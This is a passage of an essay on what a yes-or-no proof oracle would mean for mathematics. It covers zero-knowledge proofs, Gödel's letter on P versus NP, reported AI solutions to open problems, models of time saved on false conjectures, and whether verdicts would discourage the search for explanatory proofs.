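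The length of the shortest proof is another clue. A user can add a lemma to the axioms and find out how much shorter the shortest proof becomes. If it drops from a million symbols to a thousand, the lemma probably contains most of the difficulty. The user still needs some judgement, because adding the theorem itself as an axiom would shorten the proof most of all. Length also isn't the same as difficulty, since a short proof can be very hard to find. Dean and Naibo use Michael Detlefsen's term "discovermental complexity" for how hard it is to come up with a proof.

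### Proofs that reveal nothing but the truth of a statement

Cryptographers have worked on the opposite problem of how to convince somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs to do this in the 1980s, and Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson soon devised a simple one. In their example, Alice has coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, which can be very hard to do, and she wants to convince Bob of this without showing him the colouring.

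Alice secretly shuffles her colours, for example by swapping red and blue everywhere, and covers every country with a card. Bob chooses a border. Alice lifts the cards on either side of it, and Bob sees two different colours. Then she covers the map, shuffles the colours again, and lets him choose another border.

If Alice has no valid colouring, at least one border must have the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, Bob has at least a 1 in 100 chance of picking such a border in each round. Her chance of passing all 2,000 rounds is at most 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, less than one in 500 million. Bob has seen only pairs of different colours in random order, which he could have produced himself with a die. Because of the shuffling, he can't combine what he saw in one round with what he saw in another.

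The trick works for theorems too. Lance Fortnow explains in his Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that colouring a map with three colours is one of tens of thousands of problems that computer scientists can translate into one another. Finding a proof of limited length is another. So someone with a formal proof of a famous conjecture could turn it into a coloured map and convince Bob that the proof exists, while revealing nothing about the argument except a limit on its length. In practice, encrypted messages replace the cards.

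Bob can't pass his conviction on, so in Easwaran's terms the proof isn't transferable. A recording of the session would persuade nobody else, because he and Alice could have agreed on the borders in advance.

Bob has no idea how to colour the map after 2,000 short answers, while PYTHIAGORA's user can turn a million short answers into a proof. Bob can't combine his answers because Alice reshuffles the colours and accepts only one type of question. If she agreed to confirm or deny any statement about her original colouring, such as "France and Poland have the same colour", he would soon know the whole colouring. Zero-knowledge proofs show that a person can learn that something is true and nothing more, but only if whoever answers refuses to take other questions.

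### Gödel's letter

No program can match the oracle, since Church and Turing proved that no program can always tell even whether a statement has a proof. A program can always tell whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, because there are only finitely many strings to try, but trying them all can take very long.

Gödel (1956), in the letter *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, imagined a machine that takes a formula and a number n and determines whether the formula has a proof of n symbols. Let T(n) be the number of steps the best such machine needs in the worst case. Gödel knew only that T(n) must grow at least in proportion to n. If it grew no faster than that, or even like n², machines could do all of mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions except choosing the axioms. A mathematician would pick a very large n and could give up on the problem if the machine found no proof.

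Gödel thought this entirely possible. It would mean reducing the number of steps from N, the number of strings to try, to about log N or (log N)², and he pointed out that mathematicians already knew of reductions this large. One of his examples was deciding whether a number is the remainder of some square on division by a prime. Testing squares one by one to find out whether 5 is such a remainder for 101 could take 50 tries. By the law of quadratic reciprocity, it is one exactly when 101 leaves the remainder of a square on division by 5. 101 leaves 1, which is a square, so the answer is yes, and 45² = 2,025 = 20 × 101 + 5 confirms it. Gödel also wondered how quickly a machine could tell whether a number is prime. Mathematicians have since found a method whose running time grows only like a fixed power of the number of digits.

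According to Urquhart's *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory* (2014), the letter came to light around 1989, and its question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly, where "quickly" means in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Checking a proof is quick, so if P = NP, finding a proof of reasonable length is quick too. P versus NP is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls an old joke that anyone who proved P = NP could use the result to solve the other six and collect seven million.

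Gödel wrote only about yes-or-no questions, but his fast machine would also have supplied the proofs. A proof of n symbols can be found one symbol at a time by repeatedly determining whether some proof of that length begins with a given string. A yes to each of these n questions is quick to check, so if P = NP, a computer could answer them all in a reasonable time.

### The argument that finding proofs is inherently hard

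Dean and Naibo argued in 2024 that nothing like Gödel's machine was in prospect. They assume that finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and that the complexity of deciding provability is a fair measure of how hard it is to find them. They add that this complexity is very high, and that no computer people can build will make such complex problems easy. They conclude that artificial intelligence won't make open questions substantially easier to settle.

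Their claim about complexity rests only partly on undecidability. Around 1930, Mojżesz Presburger showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any such algorithm needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n, for a fixed c > 0 and all large enough n. When cn is 10, that number has 309 digits. Rabin concluded that a general theorem prover would encounter short sentences whose shortest proofs are impractically long, even in very elementary parts of mathematics.

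These results concern the hardest cases, which may not interest mathematicians. Dean and Naibo recognise this problem and compare it to testing whether Mersenne numbers, those of the form 2ᵐ − 1, are prime, for which a special test is faster than the methods for numbers in general. The questions mathematicians choose to ask may likewise be easier than most. Dean and Naibo replied that computers had not yet settled any high-profile open question. The successes they examined came from brute force, which means generating candidates and testing each one, and concerned statements of the form "there is a number with such-and-such a property". Brute force can confirm such a statement if it is true, but it can't confirm a statement about every number, such as Goldbach's conjecture. In a later article, *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, they repeat this defence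 but concede that an automated solution to a Millennium-style question could be announced tomorrow.

In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) says that on 1 September 2026 he promised to write about AI and mathematics once AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, and that he and Fortnow agreed this might take a while. A week later, OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. GPT-6 Astra's weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture concerns every even number above 2, and statements of that form had seemed out of reach. One equivalent version of the Riemann hypothesis has the same form. In October OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, which were under 10% of those its model had attempted, according to Fortnow (2026) in *Open No More*.

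This doesn't affect the theorems that Dean and Naibo cite, but their use of worst-case complexity to measure the difficulty of mathematicians' actual questions now looks wrong. People tend to ask questions that connect with what they already know, and evidently many of these have proofs that a machine can find. Dean and Naibo are still right that no machine will succeed on every question. That limit also appears in practice, with a failure rate above 90% on one large collection of open problems, although a failed attempt doesn't show that a machine will never solve the problem.

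### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

One result of 2026 bears on the theory as well. 3-SAT is the version of SAT in which each bracket contains at most three variables. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that for some fixed c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables, so that each extra variable multiplies the work by at least a fixed factor. This is the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In the last week of October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with an algorithm that takes

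2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, where O stands for an unspecified constant factor. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the average factor per variable creeps down towards 1. Both proofs have versions in Lean, and researchers posted simpler ones within days.

The way Anthropic's system found its algorithm is further evidence that such systems do not succeed only by brute force. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input and 14 million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). Even at one attempt per token, that would not be enough to try every string of 24 bits, so the model did not go through possible proofs one by one.

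*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extended the result to every problem whose solutions a machine can check in t steps, and showed that any such problem can be solved in at most 2^(O(t/√log t)) steps. Gödel's question is one of these problems. If a machine can check a proof of n symbols in a number of steps proportional to n, it can decide whether one exists in 2^(O(n/√log n)) steps. For n = 1,000,000, with the unknown constants set to 1, the number of steps falls from 2^1,000,000 to about 2^224,000. That is still far more than the roughly n² steps Gödel had hoped for, which would be 10¹², or a few minutes' work for an ordinary computer.

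With their real constants, the algorithms offer no gain on any formula that anyone could write down. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) improved Anthropic's method and still estimated that it would overtake the best existing algorithms for general 3-SAT only at about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables. He also argued that no algorithm built on the same plan could overtake them below about 2^6,000 variables. Fortnow expects that no version will beat the methods that practical SAT programs already use.

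Even in theory the gain is limited. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other famous NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) notes that a weaker hypothesis remains plausible, namely that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. If that is right, searching for proofs will still take close to exponential time in the worst case.

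P versus NP remains open. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, its counterpart for algebraic formulas, in November 2026. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and that he won't live to see a proof "by man or machine". He also warns against reading too much into the answer, because P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two might differ while neural networks still do well on the problems people care about. The mathematics of 2026 looks more like the second possibility.

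In November Fortnow asked his readers what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they couldn't already do by other means. One answer, suggested by Gödel's letter, is that a mathematician with a fast enough algorithm could learn that a conjecture has no proof of fewer than a billion symbols, and stop looking for one. When a present-day system fails to find a proof, one of that length may still exist.

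## The argument that it helps by exposing false conjectures

The main practical argument for the oracle is that a mathematician who learns that a conjecture is false can stop trying to prove it. Mathematicians spend a good deal of their limited research time on statements that turn out to be false. If they could check a conjecture with the oracle before starting, they could use the time saved to look for the reasons behind true statements. If they did, people would understand more mathematics than before, even though the oracle gives no reasons.

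Research time is scarce, but it is less clear how much of it mathematicians spend on false conjectures and whether that time is wasted.

### Guessing what is true

Mathematicians already try to do part of what the oracle would do when they judge how likely a statement is to be true. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, calls this a fundamental part of research, because problems take too long to solve to choose blindly. These judgements matter even more within a single problem. To prove that P implies Q, a mathematician often looks for an intermediate statement R such that P implies R and R implies Q. There may be several candidates, so the mathematician has to decide which to try first and when to give up on it.

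In the earlier theorem, P is "n is a prime greater than 3" and Q is "n² − 1 is a multiple of 24". If R is "n is odd", P implies R, but R doesn't imply Q, because 3² − 1 = 8. If R is "n is one more than a multiple of 6", R implies Q, but P doesn't imply R, because R is false for the prime 5. If R is "n is not a multiple of 2 or 3", both implications hold. The oracle could test each candidate for R with two questions, whereas in real research testing one implication might take months.

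The oracle would also confirm both implications if R were just P, which would be no progress. Its answers about R rule out bad candidates but don't rank the good ones. Gowers's mathematicians want to know which statements have easy proofs and interesting consequences, as well as which are true.

If experts nearly always guessed right, even this would save them little time. Lipton (2010), in *Guessing the Truth*, doubts that they do, and lists about a dozen guesses by leading mathematicians, or by most of a field, that proved wrong or doubtful. In 1769 Euler made a conjecture which implies that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found an exception in 1966:

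27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

David Barrington proved that a program that carries only a fixed number of bits from one step to the next can determine whether most of its input bits are 1s. Most researchers had thought this was impossible, because so small a memory can't hold the count. Lipton, a computer scientist, had made the same wrong guess and had worked hard to prove it.

Lipton also tells of the topologist Christopher Zeeman, who tried for almost ten years to prove that certain knots cannot be untied, then tried to prove the opposite and succeeded within hours. A "false" from the oracle could have saved him most of a decade. But a reader pointed out that Lipton misstates the theorem, so the ten years may not be exact either.

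It isn't always clear what the experts believed. Lipton writes that people had long believed Warren Hirsch's 1957 conjecture about the corners and edges of many-sided solids, which Francisco Santos refuted in 2010, but one reader replied that many had disbelieved it. Lipton's list also can't show how often mathematicians guess right, because he was looking for wrong guesses.

Nobody seems to have measured how much research time mathematicians spend on false statements. In *Counterexample generators for mathematicians*, Bentkamp (2020) asked other Lean users for the source of a remark that a computer able to spot false conjectures would save mathematicians 50% of their time. He only vaguely remembered the remark, and the archived thread contains no reply.

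The remaining evidence is individual stories. In July 2026 an AI system found a counterexample that settled a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard recalled once working hard on it for a week, in a blog post that the forum user skybrian quotes in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. Another researcher quoted there had spent many weeks on the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture about flows in networks, which also turned out to be false. That researcher had looked for both a proof and a disproof, so a verdict would have saved only some of those weeks.

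### A model of the time saved

A simple model shows what the saving depends on. Its numbers are invented. A mathematician needs one true lemma and tries candidates one at a time. Each candidate is true with chance p, independently of the others, and each false one costs her c months before she gives it up. The chance that she meets exactly k false candidates before the first true one is (1 − p)ᵏ × p, which makes the average number of false ones (1 − p)/p. An oracle that exposed them at once would therefore save her, on average,

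(1 − p)/p × c

months. With p = 0.4 and c = 3, this is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 months.

She still has to prove the true lemma. If that takes her a year, the oracle shortens the whole job from 16.5 months to 12, or by 27%. The oracle would save half her time, as in the remark Bentkamp remembered, only if her false candidates together took as long as the true one.

Now suppose that each failure also gives her ideas that save b months of work elsewhere. If she would have missed these ideas by dropping the false candidates, the oracle saves her only

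(1 − p)/p × (c − b)

months. With p = 0.4, c = 3 and b = 1, the saving falls to 3 months. If b is greater than 3, the oracle costs her time.

| Chance that a candidate is true | Months saved if b = 0 | Months saved if b = 1 | Months saved if b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 3 | −1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

If failures teach nothing, the oracle saves about three weeks for someone with good judgement, whose candidates are true four times in five, and a year for someone whose candidates are true only one time in five. The time c spent on each false candidate matters just as much. Many false lemmas fail on the first small example anyone tries, and for those the oracle saves only an afternoon.

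The model also doesn't cover how she uses the time. She might look for a better explanation of her lemma, as the argument for the oracle requires, or start on the next problem. If she moves on, the oracle would help her prove more theorems, but her understanding would grow only as far as the proofs explained them.

### What failed attempts are worth

Gowers's career suggests that b can be large. As a young man he spent a long time trying to prove a theorem about Banach spaces (spaces, often with infinitely many dimensions, whose points have a notion of length). The theorem would have solved a famous open problem. He failed, and somebody later discovered a highly ingenious counterexample. He doesn't regard the time as wasted, because some of his ideas were extremely useful to him in solving other problems.

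In principle, the oracle couldn't have hurt Gowers, because he could still have worked on the false statement if that was worth his while. But nobody knows in advance what they will learn from a failure. He presumably kept going because he hoped to solve a famous problem, and it is hard to imagine him putting in the same effort for the by-products alone if he had known the statement was false.

But one successful mathematician's story doesn't show that failed attempts are usually worthwhile, because people rarely write about the ones that led nowhere. If Gowers hadn't spent months on the false theorem, he would have spent them on other mathematics, which would have had by-products too. Only the difference between the two sets of by-products should count towards b. The objection shows that the oracle could make some people lose time, but it gives no reason to expect a loss on average.

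Gowers also says that for some problems there is virtually no difference between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample, because a good way to prove a true statement is to try to disprove it and examine why the attempts fail. This reduces the effort an oracle would save by exposing false conjectures, but it doesn't make the oracle a hindrance.

Trying to prove a false conjecture can also reveal a counterexample. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. Someone trying to prove that it always does has to rule out every possible factor, including 41. Since the formula equals n(n + 1) + 41, it is a multiple of 41 exactly when n(n + 1) is, and this happens when n = 40. The attempted proof has produced a counterexample, 40² + 40 + 41 = 1,681 = 41², so an oracle's "false" would have saved this person very little work.

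Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, describes one of the standard ways to find an object with some unusual property. Mathematicians first try to prove that no such object exists, and may arrive at a lemma that would be enough to prove it. They then look for an object that violates the lemma. Such an object may be easier to find, and it sometimes has the unusual property too. Even when it doesn't, the search is narrower, because any object with the property must violate the lemma.

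People who knew from the oracle that a conjecture was false might still try to prove it to find out where it fails, and they would then learn much of what failed attempts teach. According to Gowers, there are also problems for which trying to disprove a true statement gets nobody any closer to a proof. The oracle would save the most effort on problems like these, where work on the wrong side teaches little about the right one.

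### What a bare "false" leaves out

Once people know that a conjecture is false, they usually want to know how badly it fails and what is true instead. A counterexample often helps with both. The conjecture that n² + n + 41 is always prime fails at n = 40, which gives 41². Anyone who sees why can immediately find the exception to n² + n + 17, which is n = 16, giving 17². In general, n² + n + q equals q² when n = q − 1, so no formula of this kind gives only primes. A bare "no" from the oracle would have ruled out only the first formula.

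The Jacobian conjecture, a much harder example, concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two points to the same place. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Fortune (2026) reported that the map's determinant is −2 at every point, yet it sends three different points to the same place. Anyone can check this by calculation. An oracle that answered only "false" would not have revealed which map fails or how many variables it needs.

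Sometimes the most valuable part of a disproof is its method. Paul Erdős had conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved it. The model built its arrangements of points from number systems that extend the whole numbers, like the numbers a + bi in Avigad's example. The mathematician Will Sawin told Gizmodo that people had tried related ideas, and that the key new step was to let the degree of the number system grow. The degree is roughly how many ordinary coordinates each number needs, so the system of numbers a + bi has degree 2. If an oracle had said the conjecture was false, people would have been encouraged to look for better arrangements, but they would still have had to come up with the idea of raising the degree.

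Some counterexamples are less instructive. Lander and Parkin's equation is easy to check, but it gives little idea of why those five numbers work or where to find others. Someone who wanted to understand sums of fifth powers would have learned little more from it than from a bare no.

Mathematicians have occasionally refuted a conjecture without finding a counterexample. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, among the whole numbers from 1 up to any limit above 1, at least half have an odd number of prime factors (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). In 1958 Brian Haselgrove proved that this fails at some limit, but he did not find one. Others later established that it first fails at 906,150,257. With the oracle, they could have found this number in about thirty questions by repeatedly halving the range, as in the search for a factor of 8,051.

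A patient user could extract many counterexamples in this way. Some infinite objects have no finite description to extract, but the user could then ask for a proof that the object exists. A user who is told only "false" can therefore learn much more by asking further questions. But the result may be something like Lander and Parkin's equation, which settles the question without explaining the answer.

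### What a bare "true" adds

Mathematicians also lose time trying to refute statements that are true. A Fourier series represents a function as a sum of simple waves, and in 1913 Nikolai Luzin conjectured that for a large class of functions this sum converges at almost every point. Lennart Carleson looked for a counterexample for many years before deciding that none could exist. According to Borwein's *Exploratory Experimentation*, Carleson then needed two or three years to find a proof, and he regarded his conviction about which answer was right as the most important part of solving the problem.

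A "true" from the oracle might have spared Carleson most of the years he spent looking for a counterexample. It would have given him the confidence he gained in those years but not the experience, and he may have learned from his failed counterexamples what a proof would have to use.

Borwein also quotes Archimedes, who found results by imagining shapes balanced on a lever and afterwards proved them geometrically. Archimedes wrote that a proof is easier to supply when one already has some knowledge of the question. But his method gave him the areas and volumes, while the oracle's user has to propose a formula before asking whether it is correct.

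For famous conjectures, a "true" might add very little. Gowers says he understands pretty well why Goldbach's conjecture is true. If one treats the primes as random numbers, subject to a few obvious constraints, one can predict roughly how many ways a large even number can be written as a sum of two primes, and the predictions agree closely with calculations. But he thinks this understanding would be of limited help if he tried to prove the conjecture, because the hard part is finding techniques powerful enough to make the argument rigorous. Mathematicians had been confident of the answer for about a century, but that did not lead them to a proof. The oracle's answer is more useful for an obscure lemma, when a mathematician has no firm opinion about it and might otherwise give up on it too early.

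A "true" would also settle theorems that rest on an unproved hypothesis. Before November 2026, mathematicians had shown that many statements follow from the Riemann hypothesis, but they could not assert those statements outright without another proof. A "true" for the hypothesis would have established all of them at once. Lipton mentions the huge body of results that computer scientists have derived from Subhash Khot's Unique Games conjecture, according to which a certain problem is hard to solve. A "false" for that conjecture would leave those results without support.

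This advantage is smaller than it looks, since PYTHIAGORA's users could find out whether each consequence is true by asking directly, without deriving it from the Riemann hypothesis. The derivation would still show how the two statements are connected, if anyone still wanted to work it out.

### Partial oracles in use

Some proof assistants include tools that look for counterexamples. In Isabelle, for example, a user can test a lemma with Quickcheck, which tries many values, or Nitpick, which searches small finite structures. If the user has forgotten a condition, such as that a number must not be zero, the tool may find an exception within seconds. An exception gives the user more information than the oracle's "no" would, but if the tool finds none, the lemma may still be false.

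In *What is the point of computers?*, Buzzard (2022) predicted that within ten years computers would routinely point out counterexamples to mathematicians' ideas. He imagined a doctoral student asking a proof assistant a question and receiving either a proof or a counterexample, with references to the literature. The website π-base already supplied counterexamples in topology. Buzzard wanted this tool partly for learning, and he asked for an answer that students could study rather than a faster verdict.

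Numerical experiment is an older substitute for the oracle. Jonathan Borwein, who championed it, says it can be used to show that conjectures are false and to decide whether a possible result is worth proving. In one of his examples, the question is whether the curve −x² log x lies below another curve for every x between 0 and 1. A plot shows that it stays below x − x² but crosses x² − x⁴. Borwein's text swaps these two cases. Checking x = 0.1 is enough to reveal the mistake, since −x² log x is about 0.023 there, while x − x² is 0.09 and x² − x⁴ is 0.0099. The plot also shows where the curves come closest, which can help in finding a proof.

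An oracle would catch exceptions that experiments can miss. The bunkbed conjecture concerns any network with a copy of it placed directly above. Vertical posts join some points to their copies, and connections within the two levels are then deleted at random. The conjecture is that a point is at least as likely to remain connected to another point on its own level as to that point's copy on the other level. IFLScience quotes Igor Pak, who helped to refute it, on why nobody had been trying to: "Why look for a counterexample if the conjecture is so obviously true?" According to UCLA, Pak, Nikita Gladkov and Aleksandr Zimin constructed a network of 7,222 points in which the connection to the other level is more likely, by 1/10^6,500. Detecting this difference by simulation would take around 10^13,000 random trials. An oracle would have answered "no" immediately, but only if someone had asked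 it whether the conjecture was true.

General-purpose AI systems can also act as partial oracles. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), Gowers reports asking GPT-5 whether a lemma he needed for his research was true. He had a proof after 22 seconds, and estimated that this saved him between one and three hours.

Another of his problems was about cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all joined to one another. Large random networks almost always contain cliques of a certain size. Gowers wanted to construct networks that had no such cliques but that no fast algorithm could distinguish from random ones. GPT-5 Pro refuted each of his ideas in seconds and gave reasons. His second construction failed partly because many pairs of points had too many neighbours in common. Gowers then noticed that a similar test would also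 distinguish his first construction, which GPT-5 Pro had rejected on other grounds, from a random network. With one explanation for both failures, he asked the reverse question, whether every network that passes strong tests of this kind must contain a large clique. He got no useful answer, but studying why his ideas failed had led him to the question. A yes-or-no oracle would have saved him the same time, but he would have had to find the explanation for the failures by himself.

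In the project with the lemma, Gowers later asked GPT-5 whether the lemma would still hold under a weaker assumption. GPT-5 answered that it would not and gave a counterexample, which fooled him at first. He began to doubt the counterexample while writing his report. GPT-5 Pro then proved that it didn't meet the lemma's conditions, and helped him find a paper that appears to contain the result he wanted. If GPT-5 had answered only "false", Gowers would have had no counterexample to re-examine, and he might well have abandoned a lemma that appears to be true.

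## The argument that it harms by removing the reason to look for proofs

The time that an oracle saves adds to understanding only if mathematicians spend it looking for reasons. Rav expected them to stop looking. His forecast has five steps:

1. New concepts and methods arise mostly while people search for proofs.
2. People search for a proof of a statement because they don't know whether it is true.
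3. The oracle tells them whether it is true as soon as they ask.
4. So people who have the oracle stop searching for proofs.
5. So new concepts and methods mostly stop arising.

Rav does not number the steps himself. In a passage that Weatherall and Wolfson quote, he calls new concepts and methods "inextricably bound to the search for and the discovery of proofs". The forecast depends just as much on the second step, a strong claim about why people search for proofs. If they also search for other reasons, they may keep searching after the oracle has answered.

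### What people find while looking for a proof

In Atiyah and colleagues' *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), the mathematical physicist Albert Schwarz told a story about Carl Friedrich Gauss that illustrates the first step. It concerns two numbers that seem unrelated.

One of the numbers comes from a procedure that starts with 1 and √2. The first step replaces this pair with their average, 1.20711, and the square root of their product, 1.18921. After two more such steps, both members of the pair are 1.198140235 to nine decimal places. The other number is the circumference of a circle divided by the length of a lemniscate, a figure-eight curve, drawn inside the circle so that it just reaches it at both ends. This number is also 1.198140235 to nine decimal places.

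Gauss conjectured that the two numbers are exactly equal. He could have calculated more digits until a coincidence was as unlikely as he wished. Instead he found a proof, and in doing so he discovered properties of elliptic functions, which repeat in two directions as the sine function repeats in one. Schwarz considers these properties much more interesting than the equation. If Gauss had asked an oracle and stopped when it answered "true", he would have learned only that the numbers are equal.

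A search for a proof can produce new methods even when it fails. Around 1920, for example, Viggo Brun worked on Goldbach's conjecture by refining the ancient method of sieving out multiples to find primes. He didn't prove the conjecture, but he showed that every large enough even number is the sum of two numbers with at most nine prime factors each, and number theorists have since used sieves on many other problems. Rav held that wrong or inadequate proofs are a main source of new concepts too.

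People who disagree about much else accept that looking for a proof can produce insight. In *Theoretical mathematics*, Jaffe and Quinn (1993) defend rigorous proof mainly because it makes results reliable, but they add that the search often yields unexpected insights, as laboratory work does.

Some concepts do come before the search for a proof. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis writes that the hard part of one of his best theorems was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions to express it. Once he had them, he knew that a proof would be straightforward. But Bessis also quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who says that nobody can find the right definitions by pure thought, and that one has to find problems on which progress requires a new concept. So Rav's first step probably holds for much of mathematics, though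 not for all of it.

### Looking for a proof of something already known

Gauss's story also counts against Rav, because Gauss was practically certain of the answer before he had a proof. He looked for one anyway.

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, also expects her colleagues to keep looking for proofs that explain. In the Science Friday radio interview *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026), she responded to a recording of the mathematician Steven Strogatz predicting that computers would become like oracles, producing correct mathematics that nobody understands. Riehl agreed that an oracle for theorems would leave mathematicians unsatisfied. But she said that when a proof fails to explain its conclusion, they look for one that does, and that they celebrate people for re-proving old theorems "almost as much" as for proving new ones.

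Schwarz gave the example of mirror symmetry in the 1990s. This idea from physics predicts certain numbers in geometry, and people had checked its predictions so often that they could hardly doubt them. Schwarz wrote that neither physicists nor mathematicians were content with this, because they wanted to know why the numbers agreed.

Being convinced that a statement is true can even lead someone to look for a proof. Bernard Malgrange proved an important theorem about smooth functions that René Thom had suggested to him as a conjecture. Christopher Zeeman quotes Malgrange's admission that Thom first had to make a great effort to overcome Malgrange's scepticism. A yes from an oracle would have overcome it immediately.

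These examples refute the claim that people look for proofs only when they don't know the answer. They are weaker evidence of how much searching would remain with an oracle. Riehl was speaking from experience of the profession and offered no figures, and the theorems people re-prove tend to be famous. Many mathematicians might like to know why an obscure lemma holds but be unwilling to spend three months finding out.

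The oracle would probably do the most harm with obscure lemmas. Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, remarks that people sometimes want an established result only to quote and rely on it. An oracle would fully meet that need. At present, a mathematician who needs a lemma for a longer argument has to prove it herself or find somebody who has. With the oracle, she would ask whether it is true, get a yes and move on. She would usually miss nothing of interest, but the proof of a dull lemma occasionally contains a new idea, and nobody can tell beforehand which proofs will.

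Jaffe and Quinn suspect that mathematicians pursue rigour mainly because of the advantages of a reliable literature. If they are right, the oracle would remove most of the pressure to write careful proofs, even if everybody stayed as curious as before. A strict professional rule could maintain that pressure. Thom thought it unethical for researchers to use a result whose proof they don't understand, except to refute it. Under his rule, nobody could use a verdict in place of a proof. But mathematicians don't generally follow it. Thurston reports that they were quick to quote one of his theorems, partly because they trusted him and the experts he had explained it to.

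### Curiosity and credit

Rav's argument is stronger if it concerns rewards rather than curiosity. Thurston describes a real joy in mathematics, but he adds that mathematicians also seek appreciation and compete for jobs, promotions and prizes. They commonly judge one another by the theorems they get credit for. If they get no credit for proving a statement the oracle has already settled, they may stop looking for such proofs while still wishing somebody would find them.

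A simple inequality shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose a mathematician will work on a proof only if

E + C ≥ A,

where E is what understanding the theorem is worth to her, C is the credit she would get, and A is the value of the best other use of her time. With the invented values E = 3, C = 5 and A = 6, she does the work, since 3 + 5 = 8. Now the oracle confirms the theorem. If her colleagues then regard the matter as closed and C falls to 1, the total is 4 and she turns to something else, although she is exactly as curious as before. If C falls only to 4, the total is 7 and she carries on.

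Riehl's remark that people celebrate new proofs of old theorems "almost as much" suggests that C would fall only a little. Jaffe and Quinn note that mathematicians traditionally don't give credit twice for the same result, which is a reason to expect a larger fall. The effect would also depend on the person. For example, C would matter less to a professor with a permanent post, who can follow her curiosity, than to someone who needs a job next year.

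The oracle would lower A too, because it would settle the other open questions. If credit for every theorem fell together, a mathematician would have no better-rewarded theorem to switch to, and she might as well work on the one she was most curious about. This applies only to people who stay in mathematics. Someone who could work in a bank instead will compare E + C with a salary that the oracle hasn't changed.

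### How mathematicians left foliation theory

The best-known case of people leaving a subject because somebody had answered its questions too fast comes from Thurston's own work on foliations. A foliation divides a space into layers that fit together smoothly, like the pages of a closed book. One can divide the surface of a doughnut into circles lying side by side, but nobody can divide the surface of a ball into curves this way without the pattern breaking down at one or more points.

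When Thurston took up foliations as a graduate student, several kinds of mathematicians were focused on them. He quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems, including one that states exactly which spaces have foliations. He published at least the most important ones, but he proved theorems faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, people began to leave the field. Mathematicians told him they were giving or receiving advice to stay out of it because he was cleaning it out. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped studying foliations, and before long Thurston moved on as well.

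He believes the subject still had many good questions that people could probably have answered, and he thinks important work in neighbouring areas would have gone much faster if more people had stayed. He gives two reasons why they left. His papers were hard to read, because they relied on background that newcomers lacked and contained cryptic hints, such as that a certain quantity "measures the helical wobble of a foliation". He had also misjudged what his colleagues wanted. He had supposed they wanted answers, in the form of powerful theorems they could apply, but he came to think they wanted personal understanding more than knowledge, and also needed theorems of their own to get credit for.

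Thurston had received most of the credit for foliations. According to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he won the American Mathematical Society's Veblen Prize for this work in 1976 and the Fields Medal in 1982. Someone who spent those years making Thurston's proofs readable could not have expected comparable recognition.

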